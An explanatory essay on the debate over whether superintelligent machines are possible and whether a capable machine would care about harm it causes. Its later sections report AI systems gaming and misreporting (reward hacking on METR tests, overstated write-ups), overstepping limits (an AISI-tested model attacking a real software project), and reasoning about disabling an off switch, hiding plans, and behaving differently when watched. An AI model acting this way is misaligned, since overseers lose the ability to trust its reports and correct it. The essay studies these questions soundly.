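Pinker objected to Aaronson's test. He wrote that he could claim he would recognise a square circle, because it would have four equal perpendicular sides and all its points would be the same distance from the centre. Aaronson conceded that one could call a square circle a clear idea that logic rules out. But the two no longer disagreed about whether people would recognise a superintelligence if they met one, so Pinker's objection was now about what anyone could build.

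Pinker named no law of nature that a superintelligence would break, whereas a perpetual motion machine would break conservation of energy. His remarks about clairvoyance rule out a mind that knows everything, but Aaronson was asking for much less, such as a mind that surpassed von Neumann in understanding by as much as von Neumann surpassed an average person.

Pinker said that superintelligence corresponds to no single thing in the world and is "a projection of our own unconstrained imagination". Aaronson replied that the same was true of nuclear bombs and computers before anyone built them. Pinker countered with the nuclear-powered vacuum cleaner, which people predicted in the 1960s. It is physically possible but would be extremely difficult to make and barely worth having. He asked what economic reason anyone would have to duplicate an entire human.

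The nuclear vacuum cleaner is a good reminder that people don't build everything physics allows, but it is a poor comparison for a machine that makes better decisions. Nobody needs a nuclear vacuum cleaner because the ordinary kind works, while many companies and armies would pay for better decisions than their own leaders make.

### How far a faster search gets

Pinker also argued that a thousandfold increase in speed would achieve much less than it seems. The number of possible scientific theories grows exponentially with their complexity, so he thought the extra speed would be "a rounding error in the time it took to find a correct one".

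Suppose each added unit of complexity doubles the number of theories to search. A scientist who can check a million theories in a career can cover those of up to about 20 units. A machine a thousand times faster can check a billion, but it reaches only about 30 units, because ten more units multiply the number of theories by 1,024. Neither will find the correct theory if it has 100 units.

Aaronson replied that this was "a switcheroo", because the calculation describes someone who tries theories blindly. His AI was a sped-up simulation of Einstein, so it already had Einstein's talent for finding shortcuts.

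A scientist with good judgement rejects most theories without checking them. Suppose the number worth checking is multiplied by *b*, instead of 2, for each added unit of complexity. Then *N* checks are enough to reach a complexity of about

$$n = \frac{\log N}{\log b}$$

| *b* | Reach with a million checks | Reach with a billion checks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (blind search) | 20 | 30 |
| 1.5 | 34 | 51 |
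| 1.1 | 145 | 217 |

In every row, the faster searcher gets 50% farther than the slower one. As Pinker said, judgement matters more than speed, since reducing *b* from 2 to 1.5 helps the slower searcher more than a thousandfold speed-up would. But the scientist in Aaronson's example already has exceptional judgement, and getting 50% farther than Einstein would be a remarkable achievement. A machine could also have better judgement than Einstein.

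Nobody knows whether Einstein would have gone much further with more time. The computer scientist Ernest Davis imagined speeding up a mediocre scientist from 1910 who rejected relativity, atoms and Darwinian evolution. Davis expected the result to be thousands of mediocre papers and no breakthroughs. Einstein's own career gives this doubt some support, because he spent 30 years on an unsuccessful alternative to quantum mechanics. At a thousand times the speed, he would have done the same work in 11 days and might then have continued in the same way.

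Aaronson accepted that a thousand years of Einstein might produce little more than the real Einstein did, but he thought this view was radical and needed an argument. His group of different geniuses is also less likely to get stuck than a thousand copies of one man, because the copies would presumably share the same blind spots.

### Thinkism

In his 2017 essay on The Technium, Kelly uses "thinkism" for the belief that only a shortage of intelligence holds back progress. He writes that nobody can find out how cells age by reading every paper and thinking hard, because the papers don't contain enough data. Someone has to do more experiments, and cells take days, months or years to respond. He also argues that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

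Simulations don't remove the problem. Kelly points out that they run faster than the real thing only by leaving something out, and someone must then test whether the missing part mattered. A simulation of every molecule in a human body would run more slowly than the body. Pinker made a similar point when he wrote to Aaronson that "speeding up scientists a thousandfold would not speed up science a thousandfold".

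Computer scientists have a formula for this, known as Amdahl's law. If thinking takes up a fraction *f* of a project and becomes *s* times faster, while everything else takes as long as before, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

The table shows what happens when thinking becomes a thousand times faster.

| Share of the project that is thinking | Whole project becomes faster by |
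|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 80% | 5 times |
| 99% | 91 times |
| 100% | 1,000 times |

If thinking is 20 percent of a ten-year project, the two years of thought shrink to less than a day, but the experiments still take eight years, however fast the thinking becomes. If thinking is 80 percent, the project takes about two years.

The formula assumes that the scientists still do the same experiments, but better thinking should also help them choose which ones to do. If a machine needed only half as many, the first project would take four years instead of eight, making it 2.5 times faster than the original. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold can predict a protein's shape in minutes, when biologists might have spent years working it out in a laboratory. But it learned from well over 100,000 shapes that biologists had found by experiment, which supports Kelly's argument.

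Scientists can also take years to work out what their data imply. One of Aaronson's readers noted that by 1862 physicists had the mechanics and electromagnetism on which Einstein based special relativity, so a superintelligence could have discovered it 43 years earlier. That estimate is probably too high, because it is much easier to pick out the facts that matter once somebody has found the theory, but more thought would have shortened the delay.

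Kelly agrees that AI will significantly speed up discovery. His argument is strong against anyone who expects a machine to cure cancer almost immediately, but it does little to show that machines can't think far better than people. It is also weaker against the decision premise, which compares machines with people, because both have to wait for the same experiments. If a drug trial takes eight years, whoever learns more from the results still has an advantage. And in a negotiation or a cyberattack, success may depend mostly on thinking.

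Narayanan, who co-wrote "AI as Normal Technology", makes a broader version of Kelly's objection. He told Mounk, in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, that many bottlenecks stand between an improvement in AI and its effects on the world, good or bad, and that the effects will take decades to appear. Mounk recalled somebody in Silicon Valley pointing at a green field in 2017 and saying that robots would be building skyscrapers there in 18 months, which hasn't happened. But Narayanan's bottlenecks concern how quickly people put AI to use, and a machine could be far more intelligent than people for years before most companies changed how they worked.

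### The cost of copying a brain

Kelly also disputes the step in Aaronson's argument from a simulated brain to a fast one. He accepts that any computer can in theory carry out any computation, but only if it has unlimited time and memory. He thinks the material matters in practice, because only something like living brain tissue could think like a human at a useful speed. He also expects such tissue to be very expensive to grow, and the more closely it resembled a real brain, the more sense it would make to spend nine months producing an ordinary human instead.

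The best objection to the third step is that a simulation could be possible and still run far more slowly than the original. This challenges Aaronson's claim that if an AI Einstein is possible, "then it can be sped up a thousandfold". Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while a computer chip performs billions of steps a second, so a simulation could run much faster than a brain unless simulating each neuron takes an enormous number of steps.

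Progress on simulating much simpler animals has been slow. Brooks wrote in 2017 that scientists had known for about 30 years how a tiny worm's 302 neurons connect, yet members of a project to simulate the worm considered it less than half finished. By his figures, a human brain has over 300 million times as many neurons.

Copying brains may therefore be a very bad way to build a superintelligence. But no AI company depends on that method, and a machine can make better decisions than a person without thinking like one. Kelly himself expects machines to think in ways that people can't.

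### Finite, but how far away?

Kelly also argues that because temperature, space, time and speed are all finite as far as science knows, intelligence is probably finite too. He then asks of human intelligence, "Why can't we be at the maximum?"

Even if intelligence has a limit, that limit could be far above the human level. Speed has a limit too, but light travels about 30 million times as fast as a sprinter. People are clearly not at the maximum in chess or arithmetic, so Kelly's suggestion could hold only for other abilities, and he gives no reason to think it does.

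Aaronson gave several reasons to expect that minds far beyond the human level are possible. A baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, and an adult has to carry the brain around and find enough food to run it. Being good at algebraic number theory did nothing to help our ancestors survive, so evolution didn't select for it. It would be a strange coincidence if a brain that developed under these restrictions were also close to the best that physics allows.

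Most of these restrictions don't apply to computers. A brain runs on about 20 watts. A data centre that uses 200 megawatts has ten million times as much power, but that doesn't make it ten million times as intelligent. Commenting on the 2022 debate, the computer scientist Boaz Barak said that making a model ten times bigger usually makes it only somewhat better, and that making it 100 times bigger increased the total cost of training about 10,000 times. If each tenfold increase in resources brings one modest improvement, ten million times the power brings seven such improvements.

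The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who predicts human-level AI by 2029, similarly told Kelly that each new level of ability requires an exponential improvement in computing, so the levels arrive one at a time. Kelly took this as evidence against an intelligence explosion, because exponential growth in effort was not producing exponential growth in results. But steady progress can also go far beyond people if it continues for long enough. The money could run out first. If each level costs ten times as much as the last, and companies can raise their spending only another thousandfold, they will get three more levels unless somebody finds a cheaper method.

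### Imagining magic

Brooks objected to arguments in which a future machine has no limits. He doesn't claim that human-level machines are impossible. He wrote in 2017 that he would never have started working on AI if he believed that, though he wondered whether people were smart enough to build such machines.

Rodney Brooks imagined bringing Isaac Newton to present-day Cambridge and handing him an iPhone. Newton would see it play films, shine in the dark and do arithmetic. Not knowing how it worked, he couldn't know its limits. He might expect it to run forever, as a prism does, or to turn lead into gold. Brooks thinks people talk about future AI in the same way. When he doubts their predictions, they tell him he doesn't understand how powerful it will be. He replies that this is not an argument, because nobody can refute a claim about a machine that is assumed to be able to do anything.

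The warning applies to some recent statements. In November 2026 Alexandr Wang of Meta warned of losing control to a superintelligence "1,000 times smarter and more capable than humans in every field", according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. It is hard to say what evidence would count for or against this, because there is no scale on which anything is a thousand times smarter. "A thousand times faster" does have a definite meaning, but Aaronson's sped-up Einstein still has limits. He needs data, he can be wrong about quantum mechanics, and a day-long experiment feels to him like a wait of nearly three years.

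Newton could also have underestimated the iPhone. Brooks asks whether Newton would have guessed that it could reach people anywhere in the world. Without knowing how a technology works, it is hard to see either its limits or what it will be able to do.

Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes Pinker's version of the complaint, that people who fear AI start with a few assumptions and then add one dubious step after another. The worry is reasonable for long arguments, where errors build up as they do in long plans. But Aaronson's argument is short, and Pinker already accepts its first step.

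### Pinker and Alexander in 2026

Pinker has kept to his position since the debate. In a 2023 Harvard Gazette interview, *Will ChatGPT supplant us as writers, thinkers?*, he called artificial general intelligence "incoherent, like a 'general machine' is incoherent". He thought we would probably always have devices that exceed humans at some challenges and not at others. He also ruled out an "everything-deducer", partly because such a machine could know only what it could observe.

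In September 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate. Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* and called most AI doom scenarios preposterous. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander quotes Pinker's argument that any intelligent system is good at some problems and not others, and can learn about the world only through observation and experiment.

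Alexander replied that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, and that GPT-9 will be more intelligent still. In 2023 Pinker asked ChatGPT whether Mabel, who was alive at 9 a.m. and 5 p.m., was alive at noon, and it answered that there was no information about noon. Alexander cited this as one of several failures that later models overcame. He accepted that progress would eventually level off, but saw no good reason to think this would happen just before machines reached the human level. He also thought that if machines kept improving, they would eventually pass people even at the things machines do worst.

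He compared Pinker's view to a 2017 spoof paper in which Garfinkel and colleagues "prove" that no machine can be larger than a human. They argue that nobody can say what "larger" means because size has many dimensions, and a snake, for example, is long but not tall. But a cruise ship is larger than a human even though size has many dimensions.

The joke counters the claim that superintelligence has no meaning, but Pinker had moved on from that claim in 2022. The progress from GPT-3 to GPT-6 is better evidence. It makes a ceiling at exactly the human level look unlikely, though it doesn't guarantee that GPT-9 will surpass people, because companies could run out of money or useful data. Pinker's point about observation still stands, since even a much more intelligent machine would have to find things out.

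Pinker (2026) answered at length in November in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, which begins with a forecast Alexander co-wrote, in which a superintelligent AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030. In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satire of the dispute, Robbins (2026) writes that Pinker still regards intelligence as a mechanism and not an elixir.

### Proofs and experiments in 2026

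If Kelly and Pinker are right about the need for experiments, machines should make the most progress in fields that require none, such as mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI released solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics, with an average budget of three hours of computing per problem, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #189*. Alexander mentions that an unreleased OpenAI model had also solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for flowing liquids and gases.

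Common Dreams reported that in November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis while working with the company's Claude. The hypothesis concerns the pattern of prime numbers, and mathematicians had been trying to prove it since the nineteenth century.

These results make it very hard to believe that unaided human mathematicians are as good at mathematics as any mind could be. They also count against the idea that machines can't solve problems with exponentially many possibilities. The number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length, so the systems couldn't have found these proofs by trying everything and must have been good at choosing what to try. The systems still fall short of a mind that is to von Neumann as he was to an average person. OpenAI's release left 410 of the 500 problems unsolved, and Alpöge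 worked on the Riemann hypothesis together with Claude.

Machines did much worse at a task that required experiments. In "Can AI automate AI R&D yet?" (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent an AI training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After running thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew about the human method, so their results are weak evidence about whether AI can invent one.

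The models in Epoch AI's test seem to have failed at experiment because they didn't have good enough ideas about what to try, which is closer to Pinker's point about the quality of a search than to Kelly's explanation. Kelly would expect machines to succeed at thinking and fail at experiment, as they appeared to do here, but he thinks the physical world limits intelligence because cells grow slowly and colliders take years to build. The experiments in this test ran on computers, and the models were free to do many of them.

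The resources lost to a mistake may matter too. A computer can reject a faulty proof with little computation and try another, while each trial of a training method uses up part of the budget. A simpler possible explanation is that the models were different. GPT-5.6 Sol is older than the OpenAI model that solved the Navier–Stokes problem, and a newer model with no information about the human method might have matched that method.

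One test of one training method can't distinguish between these explanations. Researchers could learn more by giving the same models both kinds of problem and varying how many experiments the models can run. If the models caught up with human researchers when allowed more experiments, then the limit on experiments had been holding them back, but if they stayed behind, they would need better ideas.

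## Whether a capable machine would understand and care that it is causing harm

Even if machines come to make much better decisions than people, the risk argument also depends on them doing things that people don't want. Several critics think that a machine clever enough to do great harm would not do it by mistake.

Brooks made this objection in his 2017 essay, in answer to an unnamed writer who imagined a machine whose only goal was to make paper clips, and which invented incredible technologies to turn all the matter it could reach into them. Brooks replied that no such program could exist in the real world, because one able to subvert human society would also understand the problems it was causing. His own, much less alarming example of a machine with the wrong goal was advertising software that kept showing him flights to a city after he had bought a ticket there. He blamed badly designed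 scoring and saw no sign of great intelligence in the software.

Pinker's 2019 essay *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* discusses scenarios in which an AI system told to maintain the water level behind a dam floods a town, or one told to make people happy puts them all on dopamine drips. He called such scenarios "self-refuting" because they assume that people could design an all-powerful machine without thinking to test it, and that the machine could rewire brains but misunderstand a simple request. Choosing the action that best satisfies conflicting goals "is intelligence", he wrote, not an extra that engineers might forget to install. He said the same about working out what a speaker means from context.

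The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell gives a third version in *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'* (2019). Russell had imagined a climate-control system that restores carbon dioxide to preindustrial levels by getting rid of all the humans. Mitchell replied that nobody could simply insert an objective into a generally intelligent machine, because its objectives would develop along with the rest of its intelligence, in human society. Common sense and social judgment would restrain those objectives, and she thinks no machine could be generally intelligent without these qualities. According to Towards Data Science's *Existential risk from AI*, she expects people to "socialize" AI systems, much as they socialize children, because people will build the systems to be useful.

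Mitchell and Russell debated whether the quest for true AI was a great existential risk on the Munk Debates podcast. *Stuart Russell on The Munk Debates*, from Russell's Berkeley research centre, CHAI, announced the episode in February 2021. Mitchell asked the audience to imagine a machine that burned up all the energy in the universe to do some simple task. She said that such a machine would lack common sense that even humans have, so calling its intelligence superhuman would be a mistake.

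### Predicting, understanding and caring

A machine may be able to predict that people will object to its plan, and it may know what they meant by their instructions, but neither piece of knowledge has to change what it does. Brooks, Pinker and Mitchell all treat knowing these things and acting on them as one ability.

A swindler who sells worthless shares to a pensioner knows that she wanted a safe investment and that she will be furious when she finds out. He needs to know both to deceive her, and knowing them doesn't make him stop.

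The critics are right that a machine could hardly take over a society without understanding people. If it opened a dam without knowing that people object to floods, it wouldn't expect anyone to shut the gates, and its plan would fail. This makes catastrophe through misunderstanding alone unlikely. But the risk argument is just as strong if the machine understands people perfectly and has no reason to do what they want.

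Part of the disagreement is about what "intelligent" means. *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates*, an account of the debate, suggests that Russell used the word for the ability to influence the future in pursuit of many different goals, while Mitchell used it for something closer to being friendly or helpful. Both uses are reasonable. We might hesitate to call a company intelligent if it pursued a narrow, short-sighted goal very effectively, even if we thought it was powerful. A machine that destroyed a city to finish a simple task would not be intelligent in Mitchell's sense, but the harm would be the same.

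In the Future of Life Institute debate, Russell accused Pinker of using the word in the same way, to mean that a machine always behaves as we want. He suggested they stop using it and talk instead about what happens when somebody gives a very powerful optimiser the wrong goal.

### Hume and the orthogonality thesis

The distinction between understanding and caring goes back to the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who wrote that reason is the slave of the passions. He meant that we can use reasoning to work out how to get what we want, but we can't work out what to want by reasoning alone.

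According to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, a machine with more or less any level of intelligence could in principle have more or less any final goal. Russell illustrates this with a self-driving car that will take its passengers to any address. If engineers make it a better driver, it won't spontaneously start refusing to go to addresses divisible by 17.

Russell used the thesis to answer Brooks. If the best plan for achieving the goals people have set also causes them problems, the goals must have left out something people value. The machine may know about the problems, but they don't affect how well its plan scores, so it has no reason to change the plan. In Russell's words, "They are none of its concern." So even if Brooks is right that the machine would understand the harm, that understanding would not make people safer.

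Rob Bensinger, of Yudkowsky's institute MIRI, summed up this idea in 2013 with the slogan "the genie knows, but doesn't care." *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Barnett, 2023) quotes his objection to an obvious solution, which is to tell the machine to do what we really want as soon as it is clever enough to work that out. He argues that programmers have to give the machine that instruction at the start, when they don't fully understand human values themselves and the machine can't correct them. If they get it slightly wrong, the machine will later understand the mistake and still follow the instruction as they wrote it.

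*Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?* describes how Yudkowsky applies this to the dopamine drips. He thinks the machine would believe people's protests and realise that its programmers now regarded the goal of making people happy as a mistake. It would carry on anyway, because its goal was to make people happy and not to do what its programmers wanted.

The orthogonality thesis is only a claim about what is possible. Any surname can go with any hair colour, but red hair is more common among people with Scottish surnames. In the same way, the usual methods of building intelligent machines might nearly always produce machines that care about people, or hardly ever. Russell's reply shows that intelligence doesn't guarantee good behaviour, but we can't infer from it how often the two will go together.

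In the Future of Life Institute debate, Pinker gave a reason to expect understanding harm and caring about it to go together. Anyone who needs to persuade others has to offer reasons they can accept, and "only my interests count" fails because everybody could say it. He thought this pushes people who reason with one another towards something like the Golden Rule. The argument helps explain why people who depend on one another behave decently. But a machine would have less of this reason to be decent as it came to need people less, and one that made much better decisions than people might not need their agreement for long.

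### Pinker's own view of goals

In his 2019 essay, Pinker also argues against the fear that intelligent machines will want to dominate us. He writes that goals are "extraneous to the intelligence" and that "being smart is not the same as wanting something". People combine intelligence with a desire for power because they evolved by competing with one another, and a machine need not have that desire. A year later he called the orthogonality thesis a "fancy-schmancy" name for Hume's distinction.

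This weakens his other objection, because if intelligence doesn't make a machine want to rule the world, it doesn't make the machine want to spare a town from flooding either.

Pinker might answer that an intelligent machine would weigh the town against its other goals. Suppose the machine at the dam scores each plan by adding points for a steady water level to points for electricity.

| Plan | Water level | Electricity | Total | Effect on the town |
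|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the level exactly | 10 | 5 | 15 | Floods it |
| Let the level vary a little | 8 | 5 | 13 | None |

The machine will flood the town unless its objective subtracts more than 2 points for doing so. A more intelligent machine would predict the flood more accurately, and might find a third plan that kept the level steady without flooding anything. But it would not subtract points for the flood unless its objective already included that penalty. Russell made the same point more generally when he told Pinker that the difference between one goal and many was a "red herring". A machine's goals, however many it has, amount to a single ranking of possible futures, which can leave out things that people care about.

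Pinker's best defence is that caring comes from the engineers. Engineers design cars for more than speed, so they include brakes, a steering wheel, a muffler and a catalytic converter. If they want a machine that does what people mean, they will make that part of its objective, and test that it works before giving the machine control of anything important. The machine's understanding then protects people, because the better it understands them, the better it can do what they mean. This defence is consistent with Hume, but it would change Pinker's claim from saying that any very intelligent machine would care to saying that people will build machines that do.

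He supports this with the record of safety engineering. Death rates from accidents at home, at work and on the roads have fallen by more than 95 percent since their peaks. Russell replied that the same safety culture produced Chernobyl and Fukushima. He added that safety culture, when it works, consists of people pointing out how things could fail, as he was doing.

Pinker's figures are impressive, and he explains that they improved because governments and engineers studied accident statistics and changed their rules and designs. This approach should work well for driverless cars, because people can recall a faulty model after a few crashes, but it would not work for a machine that stopped anybody from correcting it after its first serious mistake. Brooks notes that people lived with horses, which are stronger than we are, for thousands of years without proving any theorems about them. His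 comparison has a similar weakness, because people have always been able to outwit a horse.

Russell thought the fossil fuel industry was already an example of a powerful system pursuing the wrong goal. He borrowed the example from the inventor Danny Hillis, who compares the industry to an algorithm for maximising profit. The people who work in it have their own views about the future, but those views have little effect on what the industry does. Russell said that people warned about the damage a hundred years ago, and the industry outwitted everybody else. Pinker had a simpler explanation, that people like energy and fossil fuels are the most convenient source. This is at least part of the truth, since the industry's customers wanted what it sold. Still, an organisation can go on causing a problem that the people in it understand if nothing rewards them for stopping.

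### The off-switch game

If a machine's objective is to do what is best for a person, it has a reason to pay attention when that person objects. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2016) works out when this reason is strong enough for the machine to let the person switch it off.

A robot is considering an action and has three choices. It can act at once and bypass the person, for example by disabling its off switch. It can switch itself off. Or it can tell the person what it plans to do and wait, leaving the person free to switch it off. The robot's goal is to do whatever is best for the person, but it isn't certain what that is.

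Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise, and that the person knows which.

| Robot's choice | If the action is good (60%) | If the action is bad (40%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for the person | +10 | 0 | 6 |

Waiting gives 6 because the person allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad. The robot gains 4 compared with its next best choice. If *U* is the action's value to the person and E means the average over the robot's beliefs, the gain from waiting is

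$$\Delta = E[\max(U, 0)] - \max(E[U], 0)$$

The robot's expected gain from letting the person decide can never be negative, because free information never lowers an ideal decision-maker's expected utility. The robot learns from the person's decision whether the action is good, and it gives up nothing to find out.

If a robot is certain that an action is good, its expected payoff is 10 whether it acts or waits, so it gains nothing by waiting. If there is any chance that the person will stop it by mistake, it does better to disable its off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car has the correct destination and the toddler knows very little about driving, so it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch.

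Most people's judgment falls between a toddler's and that of someone who is always right. The table shows what happens as the robot becomes more confident that its action is good, including when the person decides wrongly 5 percent of the time.

| Robot's confidence | Act at once | Wait for a perfect judge | Wait for a person who is right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 8.5 |
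| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 9.4 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9.5 |

In this example, the robot prefers waiting to acting only while the person is more likely to be right than it is. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) similarly concludes that the choice depends mainly on how confident the robot is in its own judgement and in the person's. The robot may reason better and process data faster, but the person usually knows more about their own preferences.

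These results are awkward for anyone who accepts the decision premise, because a machine that makes better decisions than people and knows their wishes well enough will stop waiting for permission, even if it means well. That may be good for people if its confidence is justified. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites work by Milli and colleagues showing that a machine that acts on people's underlying preferences can serve them better than one that obeys their literal instructions. But suppose the robot is 99 percent confident when it should be 60 percent. It will act at once and expect 9.8, but the person will get only 2 on average, instead of the 5.5 that waiting would have given.

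A difference in information can have the same effect. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) proves that when the machine and the person each see only part of the situation, the machine may have a reason to disable its off switch even if the person is perfectly rational. For example, a machine running a power station might have a sensor reading that means it must open a valve at once, while an operator who cannot see the reading would sensibly stop it. The machine would be right to go ahead, but the operator could not tell it apart from a machine with the wrong objective.

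All of this depends on the machine caring about the person. Suppose a machine's only objective is to make paper clips, and it has a plan that will certainly produce ten million. If it announces the plan, there is a 90 percent chance that people will switch it off, so it can expect only one million. It can't learn from people's anger how to make more paper clips, only that it needs to hide the plan or disable the switch. Understanding people better would make this machine more dangerous, because it could better predict which plans they would try to stop.

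Pinker doubted that machines would protect themselves at all. He pointed out that his iPhone doesn't resist when he drops it into a toilet, and that a bee dies when it stings to defend its colony. The phone is a poor example because it doesn't make plans, but the bee shows that a creature can put other goals ahead of its survival. The robot in the off-switch game does the same when it lets someone turn it off. But a creature that puts other goals ahead of its survival can still harm others, as the bee does when it stings someone.

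Russell's own proposal, to build machines that are uncertain about what people want, has a further problem that he raised with Pinker. Human preferences change, and almost anything a machine does will change them a little. A machine built to satisfy people could try to change their preferences to ones that are easier to satisfy. Russell said nobody knew which ways of influencing people's preferences would be reasonable.

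### What language models understand

Language models are some good evidence for the critics' view. If someone asks a modern chatbot how to get red wine out of a carpet, it doesn't suggest burning the carpet. Models usually work out what people mean, even when a request is vague or badly worded.

Barnett argued in October 2023 that people should be more hopeful because GPT-4 generally did what he intended and gave sensible answers to ethical questions. He contrasted this with a 2017 talk by Nate Soares of MIRI, which used the scene in Disney's *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse orders a magic broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares had called the scene pretty realistic as a fictional depiction of AI. Barnett did not expect near-future AI systems to fail so badly at such a task.

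He argued that people could ask a model such as GPT-4 which outcomes were good and get answers about as reliable as an average person's. MIRI had treated writing down what people value as one of the hard parts. If a model can do this on request, engineers could in principle use its answers as another machine's objective. They would still have to make the machine pursue that objective, but they wouldn't have to define goodness from scratch. He didn't claim that GPT-4 cared about human values, or that MIRI had believed advanced machines would fail to understand them.

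Barnett quotes Soares's view that an AI system could always have learned about human values by reading Wikipedia and watching some humans, and that the hard part was making it care. This is Hume's distinction again. It is correct but doesn't fully answer Barnett, because engineers can use a model's knowledge of human values even if the model doesn't care about them, as long as it reports that knowledge honestly.

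Barnett also anticipated the objection that average human judgement isn't good enough for a machine far more powerful than any human, but he thought it unreasonable to demand more. The objection may still matter when a machine chooses from a very large number of plans. Suppose a model judges plans well and badly overrates only one in 10,000. That would be excellent for everyday advice. But if a machine used the model to score a million plans and chose the highest-scoring one, about 100 of the plans would be badly overrated, and the chosen plan might well be one of them.

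A year later, Barnett put his case more simply. He wrote that around 2015, many people who worried about AI imagined that engineers would give a machine an exact goal and that it would follow the goal literally, with terrible results. Language models usually do what their users mean. That fairly describes how they differ from Mickey's broom, and it makes that familiar story about AI risk less convincing.

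Part of Mitchell's view has held up too. Language models acquired much common sense from human culture, without anyone programming it in rule by rule. She was wrong, though, if she thought machines would first need emotions and a sense of self. The models' aims also develop during training, much as she expected. But if engineers can't simply insert an objective, they can't be sure which one training has produced.

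MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes a harmless example from OpenAI, in which a scoring system happened to give higher marks to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Models trained with it learned to mention them, and OpenAI then used some of those answers to train further models, until several kept mentioning creatures. OpenAI certainly tested these models, and none of its engineers wanted this behavior.

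### Models that know and act otherwise

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models from several developers that got impossibly high scores on its tests by cheating. Instead of solving the problem, they exploited mistakes in the scoring program or interfered with the task setup. The models showed that they knew their behaviour didn't match users' intentions, and when METR asked them about cheating, they disavowed it.

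Telling a model not to cheat may not stop it. MIRI reports a test in which a model cheated 80 percent of the time with the original instructions, and 95 percent of the time when the instructions also asked it to use only methods that the task's designer had probably intended.

Training by trial and error helps explain how a model can know what people want and do something else. Suppose an honest attempt at a programming task passes the automatic tests 40 percent of the time, while a cheat passes 90 percent of the time unless the developers catch it. If they catch one cheat in five and give it no marks, cheating still succeeds 72 percent of the time, so training will encourage it. Honest attempts score better only if the developers catch more than about 56 percent of the cheats. The score doesn't depend on whether they would have approved of the cheats they missed. Stricter checking reduces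 cheating, but training still rewards any kind of cheating that the checks miss.

This evidence counts against the claim that understanding would be enough to stop a machine from causing harm. It doesn't show that the models have a settled wish to deceive anyone, and the harm was limited to test scores. The *Incident Report* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests what advanced models can do, describes a much more serious case. AISI runs some tests under deliberately permissive conditions, with access to the open internet and some safety filters turned off. On July 28, 2026, its security team noticed unusual data transfers during a routine test of hacking ability. The team found that AI agents had taken sustained, unapproved action against real people and organisations.

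In October AISI published an investigation into why Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had attacked a real software project during a test. The institute said no harm had resulted. When its researchers replayed the scenario, the model attacked just as often after they told it the target was a real person with no connection to the test. But when they asked it separately about such an attack, it often answered that attacking would be harmful.

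The model gave those answers in separate conversations, so they don't prove that it was thinking about the harm as it attacked. It may also have disbelieved what the researchers told it about the target. But the replay makes ignorance a poor explanation, because the model was given the relevant fact and behaved no better. Claude Mythos 5 was far less powerful than the program Brooks had in mind, but it could often recognise the harm when asked, and that ability did not stop it from attacking.

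In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, however, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) looked for signs that four leading models would sabotage research and found no confirmed case. Newer Claude models also attacked less often than Mythos 5 when AISI put them in the same scenario. Pinker would predict this pattern, in which engineers find a fault and later models do better.

However, the newer models also said more often that they were being tested. Some may have attacked less because they cared more about the target, and others because they thought somebody was watching. A test that a model recognises can't distinguish these explanations, because they predict different behaviour only when the model believes that nobody will check.
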